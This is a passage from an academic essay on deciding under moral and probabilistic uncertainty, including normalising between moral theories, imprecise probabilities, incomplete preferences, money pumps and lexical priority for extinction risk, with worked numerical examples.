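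Bostrom (2009) suggested imagining a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence, although he considered this only a metaphor. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, favour a version in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. If the official's delegates all vote for their own theory's favourite, release has a 60% chance of winning and halt has 40%. Theory 1's delegates then expect 0.6 × 10 = 6 points, and theory 2's expect 0.4 × 1,000 = 400. Delay would give them 8 and 900, so both groups gain by agreeing to vote for it, and neither has to compare its points with the other's. But the agreement must be binding, because any single delegate would do slightly better by breaking it.

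### An option that nobody wants

Normalisation can make the result depend on which options are listed. Suppose the official adds a fourth option, releasing the technology without any safeguards, which theory 1 scores at 5 and theory 2 scores at −4,000. Theory 2's scores now span 5,000 points instead of 1,000, so range normalisation changes its scores for release, delay and halt to 0.8, 0.98 and 1. The totals are 0.92 for release, 0.872 for delay and 0.4 for halt. Release now beats delay only because the list includes an option that neither theory recommends. Variance normalisation produces the same reversal.

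This is a serious problem for public decisions, because whoever writes the list of options can influence the result. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively accept it, since the alternative is to normalise over all conceivable options, and nobody can tell where a particular option falls among those. They also point out that theories, unlike voters, can't misreport their rankings to gain an advantage. That is true, but an official can still influence the result by adding options to the list.

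Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion, although MacAskill and Ord worked on both publications. They would normalise over all the decisions a person might face, weighting each by how likely she would have thought it before she had any evidence. If we normalise within each decision instead, we may have to choose A over B, B over C, and then C over A. We also can't allow for a decision mattering far more on one theory than on another. They admit that their version is much harder to use, but they are trying to define the correct choice, whether or not anyone can calculate it.

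Some dependence on the list may be unavoidable. One of their collaborators noted in the forum post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that every normalisation that is independent of irrelevant alternatives either lets one theory decide everything or sometimes chooses an option that is worse than another on every theory.

Splitting one option into two can also change the result. If the official lists delays of twelve and thirteen months as separate options, the averages and standard deviations both change. MacAskill and colleagues reply that each option should have a size, so that the two delays together count as much as the original one. This solves the problem if everyone agrees on the sizes.

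### Theories with enormous stakes

When theories share a unit, one can dominate the others because its numbers are much larger. The philosopher Brian Hedden imagines a policy that would increase the population from 6 billion to 24 billion but halve average happiness. The total view supports the policy and the average view opposes it. If a point of total happiness is worth the same as a point of average happiness, a person should support the policy unless she is more than 99.9999999916% confident in the average view. Hedden considers this conclusion crazy, but Greaves and Ord are inclined to accept it.

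Absolute prohibitions create a worse problem. If a theory forbids any action that risks extinction, however great the benefits, we might give such actions a score of minus infinity. Any credence in that theory, however small, would then be enough to rule them out. But if one theory absolutely prohibits releasing a technology and another absolutely prohibits halting it, both options have an expected score of minus infinity, and we can't use the calculation to choose between them.

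We could avoid this by giving such theories no credence, but MacAskill and colleagues think that would be overconfident, because serious philosophers have defended them. Their main reply is that the same difficulty arises without moral uncertainty, as in the Port-Royal philosophers' argument about salvation, and that nobody has a fully satisfactory solution. They also suggest treating absolute theories as rankings and applying the Borda rule.

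The first reply shows that moral uncertainty doesn't cause the problem, but an analyst still has no usable figure. The second doesn't apply to the total view of extinction, whose numbers are finite and meaningful. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention the more radical possibility of normalising theories even when we know how they compare, so that those with the highest stakes don't have too much influence. This would prevent a credence of one in a million from determining the whole result. But if the total view is true, the stakes really are that high, and normalising would hide this.

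### Whether to hedge at all

Some philosophers think we should not try to balance moral theories against each other. James Hudson argued in 1989 that hedging between them is impossible because their units cannot be compared. In 1996 Edward Gracely called the attempt "ultimately meaningless and fruitless" and recommended acting on the theory most likely to be right. The imaginary parliament counts against Hudson's argument, because its delegates can reach a compromise without comparing the theories' units.

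Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman once defended a version of Gracely's rule, but Gustafsson's later paper *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* shows that the rule can recommend a series of choices that has less expected moral value than the opposite choices, according to every theory the person finds at all likely. The Borda rule and variance normalisation can do the same, which is a reason to look for real comparisons between theories wherever possible.

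Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman reject hedging for a different reason. They think what a person ought to do depends on which moral claims are true, not on how confident she is in them, so someone who sincerely believes a terrible moral theory still acts wrongly when she follows it. Weatherson adds that a good person cares about the people she might harm and has no separate desire to do whatever turns out to be right.

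MacAskill and colleagues ask instead what a conscientious person would choose given her uncertainty. If theory 2 is true, the official ought, in Weatherson and Harman's sense, to halt the technology. But she doesn't know whether theory 2 is true, so she can't decide on that basis.

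## Ranking options only where every acceptable exchange rate agrees

The official choosing between release, delay and halt needed an exchange rate between her two moral theories. Normalisation gave her one, though nobody had shown that it was correct. She could instead call one option better than another only if it is better at every rate she finds acceptable. She could treat doubtful probabilities in the same way.

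### Four options and a range of rates

Suppose harm Y is k times as bad as harm X, and a government has four options that leave different chances of each. For simplicity, assume that X and Y never happen together, and count a 1% chance of X as one unit of expected harm.

| Option | Chance of X | Chance of Y | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 1% | 2 + k |
| B | 1% | 2% | 1 + 2k |
| C | 1% | 0.5% | 1 + 0.5k |
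| D | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.5 + 1.2k |

C has half the expected harm of A, whatever the exchange rate k is. C also beats B for every k, because it leaves the same chance of X and a smaller chance of Y. D beats B for every k because it leaves a smaller chance of each.

The rankings of the other three pairs depend on k. A and B have equal expected harm when 2 + k = 1 + 2k, so their break-even exchange rate is 1. A is better when k is above 1, meaning Y is worse than X, and B is better when k is below 1. D beats A when 0.5 + 1.2k is less than 2 + k, or when k is below 7.5. D beats C only when k is below 5/7, or about 0.71.

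If reasonable people put k anywhere from 0.1 to 10, all three break-even rates lie inside the range, and we can't rank those pairs. C is still better than A and B throughout the range, and D is better than B, so we can reject A and B, but the choice between C and D remains open. The difference between two expected harms changes linearly with k, so an option that is better at both 0.1 and 10 is better at every value between them. We therefore only have to compare each pair at those two values.

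People can agree on a complete ranking without agreeing on k. If they all put k between 2 and 7, they will all rank C first, then D, then A, then B.

### Preferences with gaps

Von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded in 1944 that a person may be unable to decide which of two alternatives she prefers. They thought a theory could do without the completeness axiom by using several numbers in place of a single utility, but they called this "a more complicated and less satisfactory set-up" and did not develop it. Ten years later, Savage considered dropping completeness but, according to Zappia, guessed that it would prove "a blind alley".

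Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a theory of this kind. He found completeness the most questionable of the axioms, even as a standard for rational people. Someone may prefer a cup of cocoa to a gamble with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, and prefer the gamble if the chances are reversed. She may still be unwilling to name the exact odds at which her preference changes, and Aumann doubted that rationality requires her to. He argued that she can still have a utility function in the weaker sense that whenever she prefers one gamble to another, the one she prefers has the higher expected utility. In a correction with the same title, Aumann (1964) added assumptions that one of his theorems needed.

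A single function of this kind leaves out her indecision. Suppose she accepts every k from 0.1 to 10, and we describe her with a function that sets k at 3. It ranks C above A and B, and D above B, as she does. But it also ranks A above B, and she has no view about that pair. Anyone who sees only the function can't tell which of its rankings she shares.

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, solve this problem by using a set of utility functions. They assume that her preferences are transitive and satisfy independence and a slightly stronger form of continuity. It follows that there is a set U of utility functions such that, for any gambles p and q,

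p is at least as good as q for her exactly when Eₚ(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in U

where Eₚ(u) is the expected value of the function u under gamble p. The theorem also works in reverse, because any preferences defined by such a set satisfy the axioms. If her preferences happen to be complete, one function is enough, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

Different sets of functions can represent the same preferences. In our example, the functions for k = 0.1 and k = 10 alone give the same rankings as the whole range from 0.1 to 10, because every function in between is a weighted average of those two. The function for k = 1 is ten-elevenths of the first plus one-eleventh of the second. Dubra and colleagues prove that two sets represent the same preferences only if they generate the same functions through such averaging and changes of zero and unit.

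A set can also describe several people. If one member of a two-person committee puts k at 0.1 and the other at 10, and the committee asserts only what both accept, it ranks the options exactly as our undecided person does. Because the theorem still assumes continuity, it does not cover a person who thinks that every chance of extinction, however small, is worse than the certain loss of 100,000 lives.

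### Probabilities as a committee

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) also describes a person with imprecise probabilities as a committee. Each member has an exact probability for every event, and the person believes only what all the members agree on. If the members' probabilities of a flood range from 0.1 to 0.4, so does the person's. When new evidence arrives, each member updates its probabilities in the usual way.

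Ranges can produce the gaps that Keynes described. If one conclusion's probability is known only to lie between 0.2 and 0.6, and another's between 0.4 and 0.5, we can't say that either is more probable or that they are equally probable. Keynes used numerical limits himself. Zappia quotes his remark about Darwin, who once thought it no more likely that someone was right on nearly all points than that a coin would land heads twenty times in a row. Keynes treated those odds, about one in a million, as an upper limit on a probability that has no number. It is less clear that he would have accepted the modern theory. He thought of probability as a logical relation and not as a strength of belief, according to the *Historical appendix* to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry.

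The theory also partly answers the problem of thin evidence. Someone who has watched a coin land heads in about half of a hundred tosses can put the probability of heads close to 0.5. For a coin she knows nothing about, she can use the whole range from 0 to 1. But the width of the range doesn't measure the weight of evidence, because more evidence can widen the margin of error, as Keynes noticed.

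### Widening the probabilities

Now suppose that each probability in the example could be a quarter higher or lower than stated, so that A's 2% chance of X could be anything from 1.5% to 2.5%. If the eight probabilities can vary separately, C still beats A, because C's highest expected harm, 1.25 + 0.625k, is below A's lowest, 1.5 + 0.75k. D still beats B, but only just, since D's highest is 0.625 + 1.5k and B's lowest is 0.75 + 1.5k.

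The ranking of C over B fails because the chance of X could be 1.25% under C and 0.75% under B. If k is 0.1, that difference outweighs C's advantage on Y. The government can still reject B, because D ranks above it. If every probability could be anywhere from half to double its stated value, no ranking would hold.

But these probabilities probably vary together. Analysts may be unsure how common some threat is, and a more common threat would raise the chance of X by the same proportion under all four options. If the options share their errors for X in this way, and likewise for Y, C still beats A and B, and D still beats B, however large the errors are. If the shared errors are at most a quarter, each break-even rate becomes a range.

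| Pair | Break-even k, exact probabilities | Break-even k, shared errors of up to a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| C and D | 0.71 | 0.43 to 1.19 |
| A and B | 1 | 0.6 to 1.67 |
| A and D | 7.5 | 4.5 to 12.5 |

People who put k between 2 and 7 would therefore keep every ranking except that of D over A.

An analyst who publishes only a range for each probability hides whether the errors are shared. In an example from the encyclopedia's entry on imprecise probabilities, an urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. The probabilities of blue and of yellow each range from 0 to 2/3, but they always add up to 2/3, which the two ranges don't show.

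### Choosing when the set is divided

The government still has to choose between C and D. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed that a person may choose any option that is best under at least one combination of the probabilities and utilities she accepts. He called such options E-admissible (E for "expected"). C is best when k is above 0.71 and D is best when k is below it, so both are E-admissible. A and B are never best, so neither is E-admissible.

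Levi's rule rejects more than just the options that some other option beats for every k. Suppose a fifth option leaves a 0.8% chance of X and a 0.85% chance of Y. Neither C nor D beats it for every k, but it is never the best of the three, because D is better when k is below 0.86 and C is better when k is above 0.57. So Levi's rule rejects it, with good reason, since a government that tossed a coin between C and D would face a 0.75% chance of X and the same 0.85% chance of Y, which is better whatever k is.

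In *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, Levi distinguishes two reasons for using a set of probabilities. A person may have an exact probability that she or an interviewer has measured badly, or she may have no exact probability at all. The same distinction applies to exchange rates. If the official has an exact k that she can't identify, one of C and D is better by her own standards, and she might learn which through more careful questioning. If she has no exact k, more careful questioning can't identify one.

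Levi lets other considerations decide between admissible options. If a government chooses the option with the less bad worst case, its choice can depend on the unit of harm. In units of a 1% chance of X, the worst case is 6 for C and 12.5 for D, both at k = 10, so the government would choose C. In units of a 1% chance of Y, we divide each expected harm by k, and the worst case is 10.5 for C and 6.2 for D, both at k = 0.1, so it would choose D. It would do better to break the tie with a consideration it left out of the calculation, such as which policy is easier to reverse.

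### Where the range ends

Critics object that the ends of a range are as arbitrary as a single number. Someone who can't say whether k is 3 or 4 presumably can't say whether the highest acceptable value is 10 or 11 either.

Changing the ends of the range affects a ranking only if one of them crosses a break-even rate. In the example with exact probabilities, the ranges 0.1 to 10, 0.5 to 8 and 0.01 to 1,000 all give the same rankings. Lowering the upper end from 8 to 7 changes the result because D then beats A, so an analyst who chose 7 should defend that choice. She can avoid choosing the ends by publishing the break-even rates and letting readers supply their own k.

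Probabilities raise a further difficulty, because ordinary evidence never narrows a range that starts out running from 0 to 1. Suppose we learn something that is ten times as likely if a theory is true as if it is false. A committee member who began at 0.5 moves to 0.91, but one who began at 0.0001 moves only to about 0.001, and other members began even closer to 0. The range therefore still runs from 0 to 1. The statistician Peter Walley replied that a range which stops slightly short of both ends can lead to reasonable conclusions, which is true, but somebody then has to choose where it stops.

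Evidence may also do little to narrow a range when opposing theories predict the same observations. A LessWrong post, *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, argues that another year without an AI catastrophe fits both the theory that disaster is coming and the theory that it isn't, so it doesn't bring people who hold different theories closer to agreement. The post claims that a thousand such years would make no difference. This is too strong, because most theories on which disaster is likely also imply that it would happen within a thousand years. The post sensibly proposes that people who disagree settle in advance which observable events would come before a catastrophe, and whether seeing one should raise or lower everyone's estimate.

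New evidence can even widen a range. In an example by the philosopher Roger White, you have no idea whether some claim is true, so your probability for it is the whole range from 0 to 1. A friend takes a fair coin, writes the claim on one side and its denial on the other, with the true one on the heads side, and paints over the coin to hide which side is heads. He tosses it, and it lands with the claim facing up. The coin has landed heads exactly when the claim is true, so your probability of heads widens from 0.5 to the whole range from 0 to 1. The same would have happened if the denial had landed facing up.

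Each committee member has reasoned correctly, though White considers the result absurd. A member who is confident of the claim now has good evidence of heads, and one who doubts it has good evidence of tails. They agreed about the coin until it was tied to the claim, and now they disagree about both. The example shows that an agency can't assume more research will narrow its ranges.

### When too little can be ranked

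If the ranges are wide enough, we can rank hardly any options. Moore's worry about distant effects is the main example. As Greaves argues in *Cluelessness* (2016), we can't use the principle of indifference to cancel these effects when our evidence about them conflicts.

Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021) compares a charity that distributes bed nets against malaria with one that grants wishes to seriously ill children. The nets save many more lives in the near future, but saving lives also affects population, economic growth and politics for centuries. Suppose a donation for nets saves ten more lives than one for wishes, while the difference in their later effects could be anywhere from 1,000 lives lost to 1,000 lives saved. The total difference then runs from −990 to +1,010 lives. Someone who cares about all the consequences can't say the nets are the better choice, and saving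 a hundred lives instead of ten would not change that.

Defenders of imprecise probability reply, in the encyclopedia's entry and elsewhere, that the theory is meant to represent this sort of indecision. A theory that ranks options when nobody knows which is better is misleading. The range may also be too wide, because an analyst who estimates each option's distant effects separately can miss errors that the two estimates share.

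Neither reply settles what the donor should do. She could choose by the near effects, as most people would, but she would need a reason to ignore the distant ones. Mogensen's objection is therefore serious if we expect a ranking rule to guide every decision. It is much weaker if we use the rule to decide what an analyst may assert, because an analyst can truthfully report that she doesn't know which option is better.

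### Elga's two bets

The philosopher Adam Elga went further in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010), arguing that rational people have exact probabilities. In the encyclopedia entry's version of his example, you are about to be offered two bets on a coin of unknown bias, one after the other. The first loses 10 if the coin lands heads and wins 15 if it lands tails, and the second does the reverse. If your probability of heads runs from 0 to 1, the expected value of each bet runs from −10 to 15, so you may refuse either. But refusing both seems irrational, because accepting both gains 5 however the coin lands.

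Someone with an exact probability can't make the mistake of refusing both bets. The first bet is worth taking if her probability of heads is below 0.6, and the second if it is above 0.4, so she always accepts at least one. Elga argued that no plausible rule for choosing with imprecise probabilities forbids refusing both.

Chandler and others found rules that forbid refusing both bets, and Elga acknowledged this in an erratum. One approach is to apply Levi's rule to whole plans, since refusing both bets is never the best plan. The drawback is that someone who has refused the first bet must then accept the second, even though she could have refused it if it had been offered alone. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele reply that refusing both can be permissible, and that the rule Chandler favours gives implausible advice in other cases. The encyclopedia's entry adds that Elga's argument, if it worked,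 would also show that no two goods are incommensurable, which seems too strong a conclusion to draw from an example about bets.

The same pattern can occur with harms. Suppose k is again between 0.1 and 10. One safety measure cuts the chance of X by 0.3 percentage points but raises the chance of Y by 0.1 points, and another cuts the chance of Y by 0.3 points but raises the chance of X by 0.1 points. Each measure is better than doing nothing at some acceptable rates and worse at others, so an agency that considers them separately may reject both. Together they cut each chance by 0.2 points, which is an improvement whatever k is. The agency can avoid this mistake without settling on an exact k, but only if the same people consider both measures together.

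## Whether every pair of harms must be ranked and every harm have a price

A government that can't rank options C and D violates the completeness axiom. Someone who would refuse to accept any chance of extinction, however small, to save 100,000 lives violates continuity. If violating these axioms is irrational, an analyst who can't give an exchange rate between two harms needs to think further. Otherwise, the gaps in her ranking may correctly describe how the harms compare.

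### Neither better nor equally good

Option C left a 1% chance of harm X and a 0.5% chance of harm Y, while option D left 0.5% and 1.2%. The government accepts any exchange rate k from 0.1 to 10, and C is better only when k is above 0.71. The government might call the two options equally good, but the small-improvement argument counts against this. If engineers reduced the chance of X under C to 0.99%, the improved option, C+, would be better than C. If C and D were equally good, C+ would also be better than D. But C+ is better than D only when k is above 0.70, so the government still can't rank C+ and D.

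One of the two options may be better even if the government doesn't know which. But Raz thinks that in some hard choices neither option is better and they are not equally good. Chang argues that such options can still be comparable, because they can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. Her best-known example compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and they don't seem exactly equal. Mozart is clearly more creative than some untalented sculptor, and we can imagine a series of sculptors from that one to Michelangelo, each slightly more creative than the last. Chang argues that such small differences can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too. Luke Elson objects that this resembles the ancient argument that a heap of sand remains a heap however many grains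 we remove, since removing one grain never makes the difference.

Broome thinks hard choices are cases of vagueness. Just as no exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest, there may be no exact point at which improving C makes it better than D. On a common account of vagueness, a vague claim is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making it precise. If we set aside the break-even rate, every k from 0.1 to 10 makes either C or D better, so "one of them is better" is true. But we can't truthfully say that C is better, or that D is. Raz would deny that either is better, and so would Chang if C and D are on a par.

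The government can still choose under any of these views. *Small amendment arguments* (Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) concludes that the small-improvement argument and two related ones need not reveal any problem for the possibility of rational choice. But choosing doesn't show that preferences are complete, though according to *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009), defenders of completeness often point out that "people, in the end, make choices". A government that picks C because it has to pick something hasn't judged C to be better.

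### Losing by two permissible swaps

A money pump is a series of trades that leaves someone worse off although her preferences allow each trade. Suppose the government has adopted C+, and a contractor offers to replace it with D. The government can't rank the two, so it may accept. The contractor then offers to replace D with the original C, and the government may accept that too. If it accepts both offers, it ends up with C, which is worse than C+.

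The loss in this example is small, but it could be much larger. The government also can't rank D against an option that leaves a 7.4% chance of X and a 0.5% chance of Y, because that option is still slightly better than D when k is 10. Two permissible swaps could therefore raise the chance of X from 1% to 7.4% without making Y any less likely. The wider the range of acceptable exchange rates, the more a government can lose this way.

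In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) defends completeness with arguments of this kind. The obvious objection is that the government's preferences allow it to make the swaps but don't require it to. But someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has a reason to make each trade that leads to her loss. Gustafsson answers with a principle of precaution, on which people should avoid situations where they could permissibly make themselves worse off and have no prospect of ending up better off. He also denies that a person may avoid the loss by sticking to an earlier plan.

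His position has some appeal. A new minister might inherit D, know nothing about C+, and be offered C. C and D would have the same consequences whatever her predecessor did. If she may accept C, it is not obvious why her predecessor should have to refuse it.

The forum post *There Are No Coherence Theorems* replies that money-pump arguments are not theorems, because they need substantive assumptions, and that a crucial assumption in the argument for completeness is probably false. A chooser can follow the rule of never taking an option worse than one she has already turned down. After giving up C+ for D, she refuses C and keeps D. The rule never requires her to act against her preferences, since she doesn't prefer C to D. A comment on another forum post, *Why Not Subagents*, adds that someone who can't foresee the trades also has no reason to change her preferences, because she doesn't know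 she could have had the better option.

The reply works for anyone who remembers what she has turned down. It implies that two governments with the same values and the same options should sometimes act differently because of their histories, but promises have that effect too. A chooser who follows the rule may also, as critics say, behave as if she had a complete ranking, but this apparent ranking depends on the order in which she received the offers, so an analyst should not use it to infer an exchange rate between the harms.

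### Hare's puzzle

Incomplete preferences cause more trouble when outcomes are uncertain. Hare (2010) introduced a puzzle in *Take the sugar*, and Doody's *Hard Choices Made Harder* explains it with two holidays. Suppose you can't rank a skiing trip against a beach holiday, even if $20 is added to either one. A fair coin decides which prize you get from each of two gambles.

| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
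|---|---|---|
| L | Skiing | Beach |
| M | Beach and $20 | Skiing and $20 |

Hare thinks you should choose M, and Wlodek Rabinowicz and Ralf Bader agree. Both gambles give an even chance of each holiday, but M adds $20. If we swapped M's heads and tails results, it would give the same holiday as L with $20 more, however the coin landed, and it is hard to see why swapping the sides of a fair coin should matter. M is also better under the rule from Dubra and colleagues, by which one gamble is better than another if every acceptable utility function gives the first a higher expected value.

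Miriam Schoenfield thinks you may choose either gamble, and so do Adam Bales, Daniel Cohen and Toby Handfield. If the coin lands heads, M gives you a beach holiday and $20, which you don't prefer to the skiing you would get from L. If it lands tails, M gives you skiing and $20, which you don't prefer to the beach holiday you would get from L. So you know before the toss that you won't prefer M's prize to L's. Schoenfield accuses philosophers who say you must choose M of an "expected-value fetish".

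Bader replies that the case for M needs only stochastic dominance, not expected value. Stochastic dominance is the principle that one gamble is better than another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching each level of goodness, and a higher chance of reaching some level. Many alternatives to expected value theory include this principle.

Lederman's *Of marbles and matchsticks* gives another reason to reject the permissive view. He imagines Mira, who collects marbles and matchsticks and often can't rank one mixture of them against another. The best-developed permissive theory, which Hare described but rejected, would allow her to refuse a coin toss that either wins her a hundred matchsticks or loses her one. She can easily rank those two outcomes, so the indecision comes from the theory. M therefore seems the better choice.

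### Doody's impossibility result

Doody thinks each side can reject the other's main principle without much embarrassment, so he looks for a contradiction among weaker principles. One says that if an option is never worse than a second and will probably be better, you are not required to prefer the second. Another, which he calls Orthogonal Equipoise, applies only when you can compare two options' outcomes in every state of the world. It tells you to be indifferent if the expected amount by which the first might turn out better equals the expected amount by which the second might.

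His remaining conditions are standard. You should prefer an option that is at least as good as another in every state and better in some. Preference and indifference should each be transitive. If you prefer one option to a second and are indifferent between the second and a third, you should prefer the first to the third.

Doody compares four gambles on a fair coin and a fair die to show that no theory of choice that allows incomplete preferences satisfies all these conditions. He assumes that you value each dollar equally, whichever holiday you get, and don't mind risk.

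| Option | Heads, die shows 1 | Heads, die shows 2–6 | Tails, die shows 1 | Tails, die shows 2–6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee | Skiing + $17.50 | Skiing + $17.50 | Beach + $17.50 | Beach + $17.50 |
| Cash | Beach + $17 | Beach + $17 | Skiing + $17 | Skiing + $17 |
| Draw | Beach | Beach + $20.25 | Skiing | Skiing + $20.25 |
| Roll | Beach | Skiing + $20 | Skiing | Beach + $20 |

Doody first shows that you should prefer Fee to Cash. Suppose you will get the beach holiday on heads and the skiing holiday on tails. One button would move the skiing holiday to heads, and another would move the beach holiday to tails. Each button moves a single prize between equally likely states, so under Orthogonal Equipoise you should be indifferent to pressing it. Pressing both swaps the holidays, so you should also be indifferent between the two arrangements. Fee, however, pays 50 cents more than Cash.

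You should also prefer Cash to Draw, because Draw's expected payment is only 5/6 × $20.25, or about $16.88. Draw is better than Roll, because rearranging the buttons makes the two options alike except that Draw's possible payment is 25 cents higher. By transitivity, you should prefer Fee to Roll.

But if the die shows anything from 2 to 6, Roll gives the same holiday as Fee and $2.50 more. If the die shows 1, Roll gives the other holiday and no money, which you can't rank against Fee's holiday and $17.50. Roll is never worse than Fee and has a 5/6 chance of being better. So you need not prefer Fee, which contradicts the previous conclusion.

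Doody suggests giving up either transitivity or the principle that favours Roll, and says that anyone who drops the principle must explain why it seems right. Roll gives the same chance of each holiday as Fee, but its expected payment is about $16.67 instead of $17.50. Compared with Fee, it usually gains $2.50 and occasionally loses $17.50. A fairly simple explanation for the principle's appeal is that this loss is easy to overlook because the holiday changes at the same time. The principle should be given up, rather than transitivity, because it takes into account how often an option does better but not by how much.

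### A gamble better than any of its prizes

Another of Lederman's puzzles doesn't depend on which prize comes with heads. Mira is offered a bet on a coin toss. On heads, she would trade two of her marbles for four matchsticks, and on tails, two of her matchsticks for four marbles. She can't rank either trade against keeping what she has, but on average the bet would gain her one marble and one matchstick.

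To show that Mira should prefer the toss, Lederman starts with a four-sided die. Its four results are winning four matchsticks, losing four matchsticks, winning four marbles and losing four marbles. Mira values each extra marble as much as the last, and likewise each extra matchstick, and she doesn't mind risk. The gains and losses therefore cancel out, and she is indifferent between rolling and not rolling. Lederman then adds four marbles to the result that loses matchsticks, and four matchsticks to the result that loses marbles, which makes rolling the die better than keeping what she has.

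Two of the results now give her four marbles and take either four matchsticks or none, which is as good to her as four marbles for two matchsticks. The other two are similarly as good as four matchsticks for two marbles. The improved die is therefore as good as the coin toss, and she should prefer the toss to keeping what she has. The argument relies on the independence axiom, because it replaces parts of a gamble with others that are equally good.

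This conflicts with a principle Lederman calls Negative Dominance, that a person should prefer one gamble to another only if she prefers some possible prize of the first to some possible prize of the second. In *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023), he proves that the principle conflicts with independence much more generally when preferences are incomplete. He also shows that someone who keeps Negative Dominance and gives up independence can still have a fairly strong theory of choice. He is not sure which to reject.

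The agency's two safety measures present the same puzzle. Each cuts the chance of a different harm by 0.3 percentage points and raises the chance of the other by 0.1. If the agency can afford only one, tossing a coin between them cuts the expected chance of each harm by 0.1 points. The toss is better than doing nothing at every k, although neither measure is. This makes sense if hard choices are cases of vagueness. At every k, at least one of the measures is better than doing nothing, so the agency knows that adopting the right one would improve matters, even if nothing settles which one that is. The result is harder to explain for someone who agrees with Raz or Chang that neither measure is better than doing nothing.

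In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) find a similar conflict between people's individual prospects and the overall outcome. Suppose nobody can rank an artist's life against a banker's. In one lottery, a coin decides which of two people becomes an artist and which becomes a banker. In another, heads makes both people artists with slightly better lives than the first lottery's artist, and tails makes both bankers. Each person has better prospects in the second lottery. But no outcome of the second is better than any outcome of the first, because whichever two are compared, one person is an artist in one and a banker in the other.

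Tarsney and colleagues present this as an argument against incomparability, although they think the most natural response for defenders of incomparability is to reject Negative Dominance. They suggest a weaker principle, which requires only that under every acceptable way of completing the ranking, some outcome of the better lottery is better than some outcome of the worse one. The agency's coin toss satisfies this principle.

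There is therefore a modest case for completeness. Lederman draws an analogy with money: it may be hard to say what a casino gamble is worth, or whether it has a single worth at all, but this gives us no reason to doubt how much a bundle of dollar bills is worth. Similarly, difficulty in ranking gambles may give us little evidence about whether one of any two outcomes must be at least as good as the other.

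### When extinction comes first

Someone might accept that every pair of options has a ranking but deny that every harm has a price. On one view, extinction is worse than any amount of lesser harm, so we should always choose the option with the lowest chance of extinction and consider other harms only when those chances are equal. Philosophers call this lexical priority because words in a dictionary are ordered in a similar way, by their second letters only when their first letters are the same.

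The view has some intuitive support. Many people think that no number of mild headaches is as bad as a death, and extinction would end every project that people might otherwise repair or resume. The view is also consistent. Gustafsson claims to have compelling money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only "almost" has one for continuity. A person who gives up many lives for a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction hasn't been tricked, because each trade leaves her better off by her own standards.

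But a difference of one in a trillion in the chance of extinction would then be enough to settle any choice. A government would have to refuse a vaccine that was certain to save a hundred million lives if the vaccine raised the chance of extinction by that amount. The government would hardly ever consider other harms, because two policies almost never have exactly the same chance of causing extinction.

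Extinction can also be compared with lesser harms through a series of small steps. Most of us would accept a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction to prevent a disaster that would kill everyone except ten thousand people, who would probably rebuild. We would also accept some small chance of that disaster to prevent one that would leave a million survivors. The series could continue down to a disaster that kills 100,000 people. If each step has an exchange rate, multiplying the rates gives an exchange rate between extinction and 100,000 deaths. Defenders of lexical priority must therefore say at which step no chance of the worse disaster is small enough to accept. The natural answer is the first step, but it is very hard to justify letting almost eight billion people die to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction.

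Giving extinction a very large but finite severity restores continuity but doesn't always avoid the practical problem. The table uses the numbers of lives from the discussion of moral theories.

| Lives lost in extinction | Certain deaths as bad as a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| 8 × 10⁹ | 0.008 |
| 10¹⁶ | 10,000 |
| 10²⁴ | 1 trillion |

Someone who accepts the last row would let all but ten thousand people die to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction, if the survivors were sure to rebuild. In practice, this view hardly differs from lexical priority.

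### Ignoring very small chances

Another reply is to treat very small chances as zero. In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon proposed ignoring any probability below one in 10,000, which was roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. He reasoned that people of that age don't worry about dying today, so they have no reason to worry about other equally unlikely events. This also answers the Petersburg paradox, because Paul can ignore the enormous prizes he is very unlikely to win.

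For extinction, Buffon's threshold is much too high, because a one-in-10,000 chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800,000 expected deaths. Any threshold also lets small risks accumulate. If a government ignores a one-in-20,000 chance of extinction from each of 200 independent technologies, it accepts a total chance of about 1%. A risk can also fall below the threshold, and so be ignored, just because an analyst divides its possible causes more finely.

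The government could apply the threshold to the total chance of extinction from all causes. This prevents the accumulation, but once the total is above the threshold, a difference of one in a trillion matters again. To avoid that, the government has to ignore small differences between chances, even when the chances themselves are large.

Ignoring small differences leads to a money pump. Suppose the government ignores any difference in the chance of extinction below one in 100 million, and receives ten million offers in turn, each of which saves one more life and raises that chance by one in a billion. It accepts every offer because it ignores each increase. By the end it has saved ten million lives but raised the chance of extinction by one percentage point, or 80 million expected deaths among people now alive. It can't ignore a difference this large, so it would pay to return to its original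 policy. Money pump arguments are most convincing against circular preferences of this kind.

Ignoring small chances is a poor defence of lexical priority because it fails when many small risks add up. It may still be a useful shortcut for isolated decisions with limited stakes.

### Relaxing both axioms for AI systems

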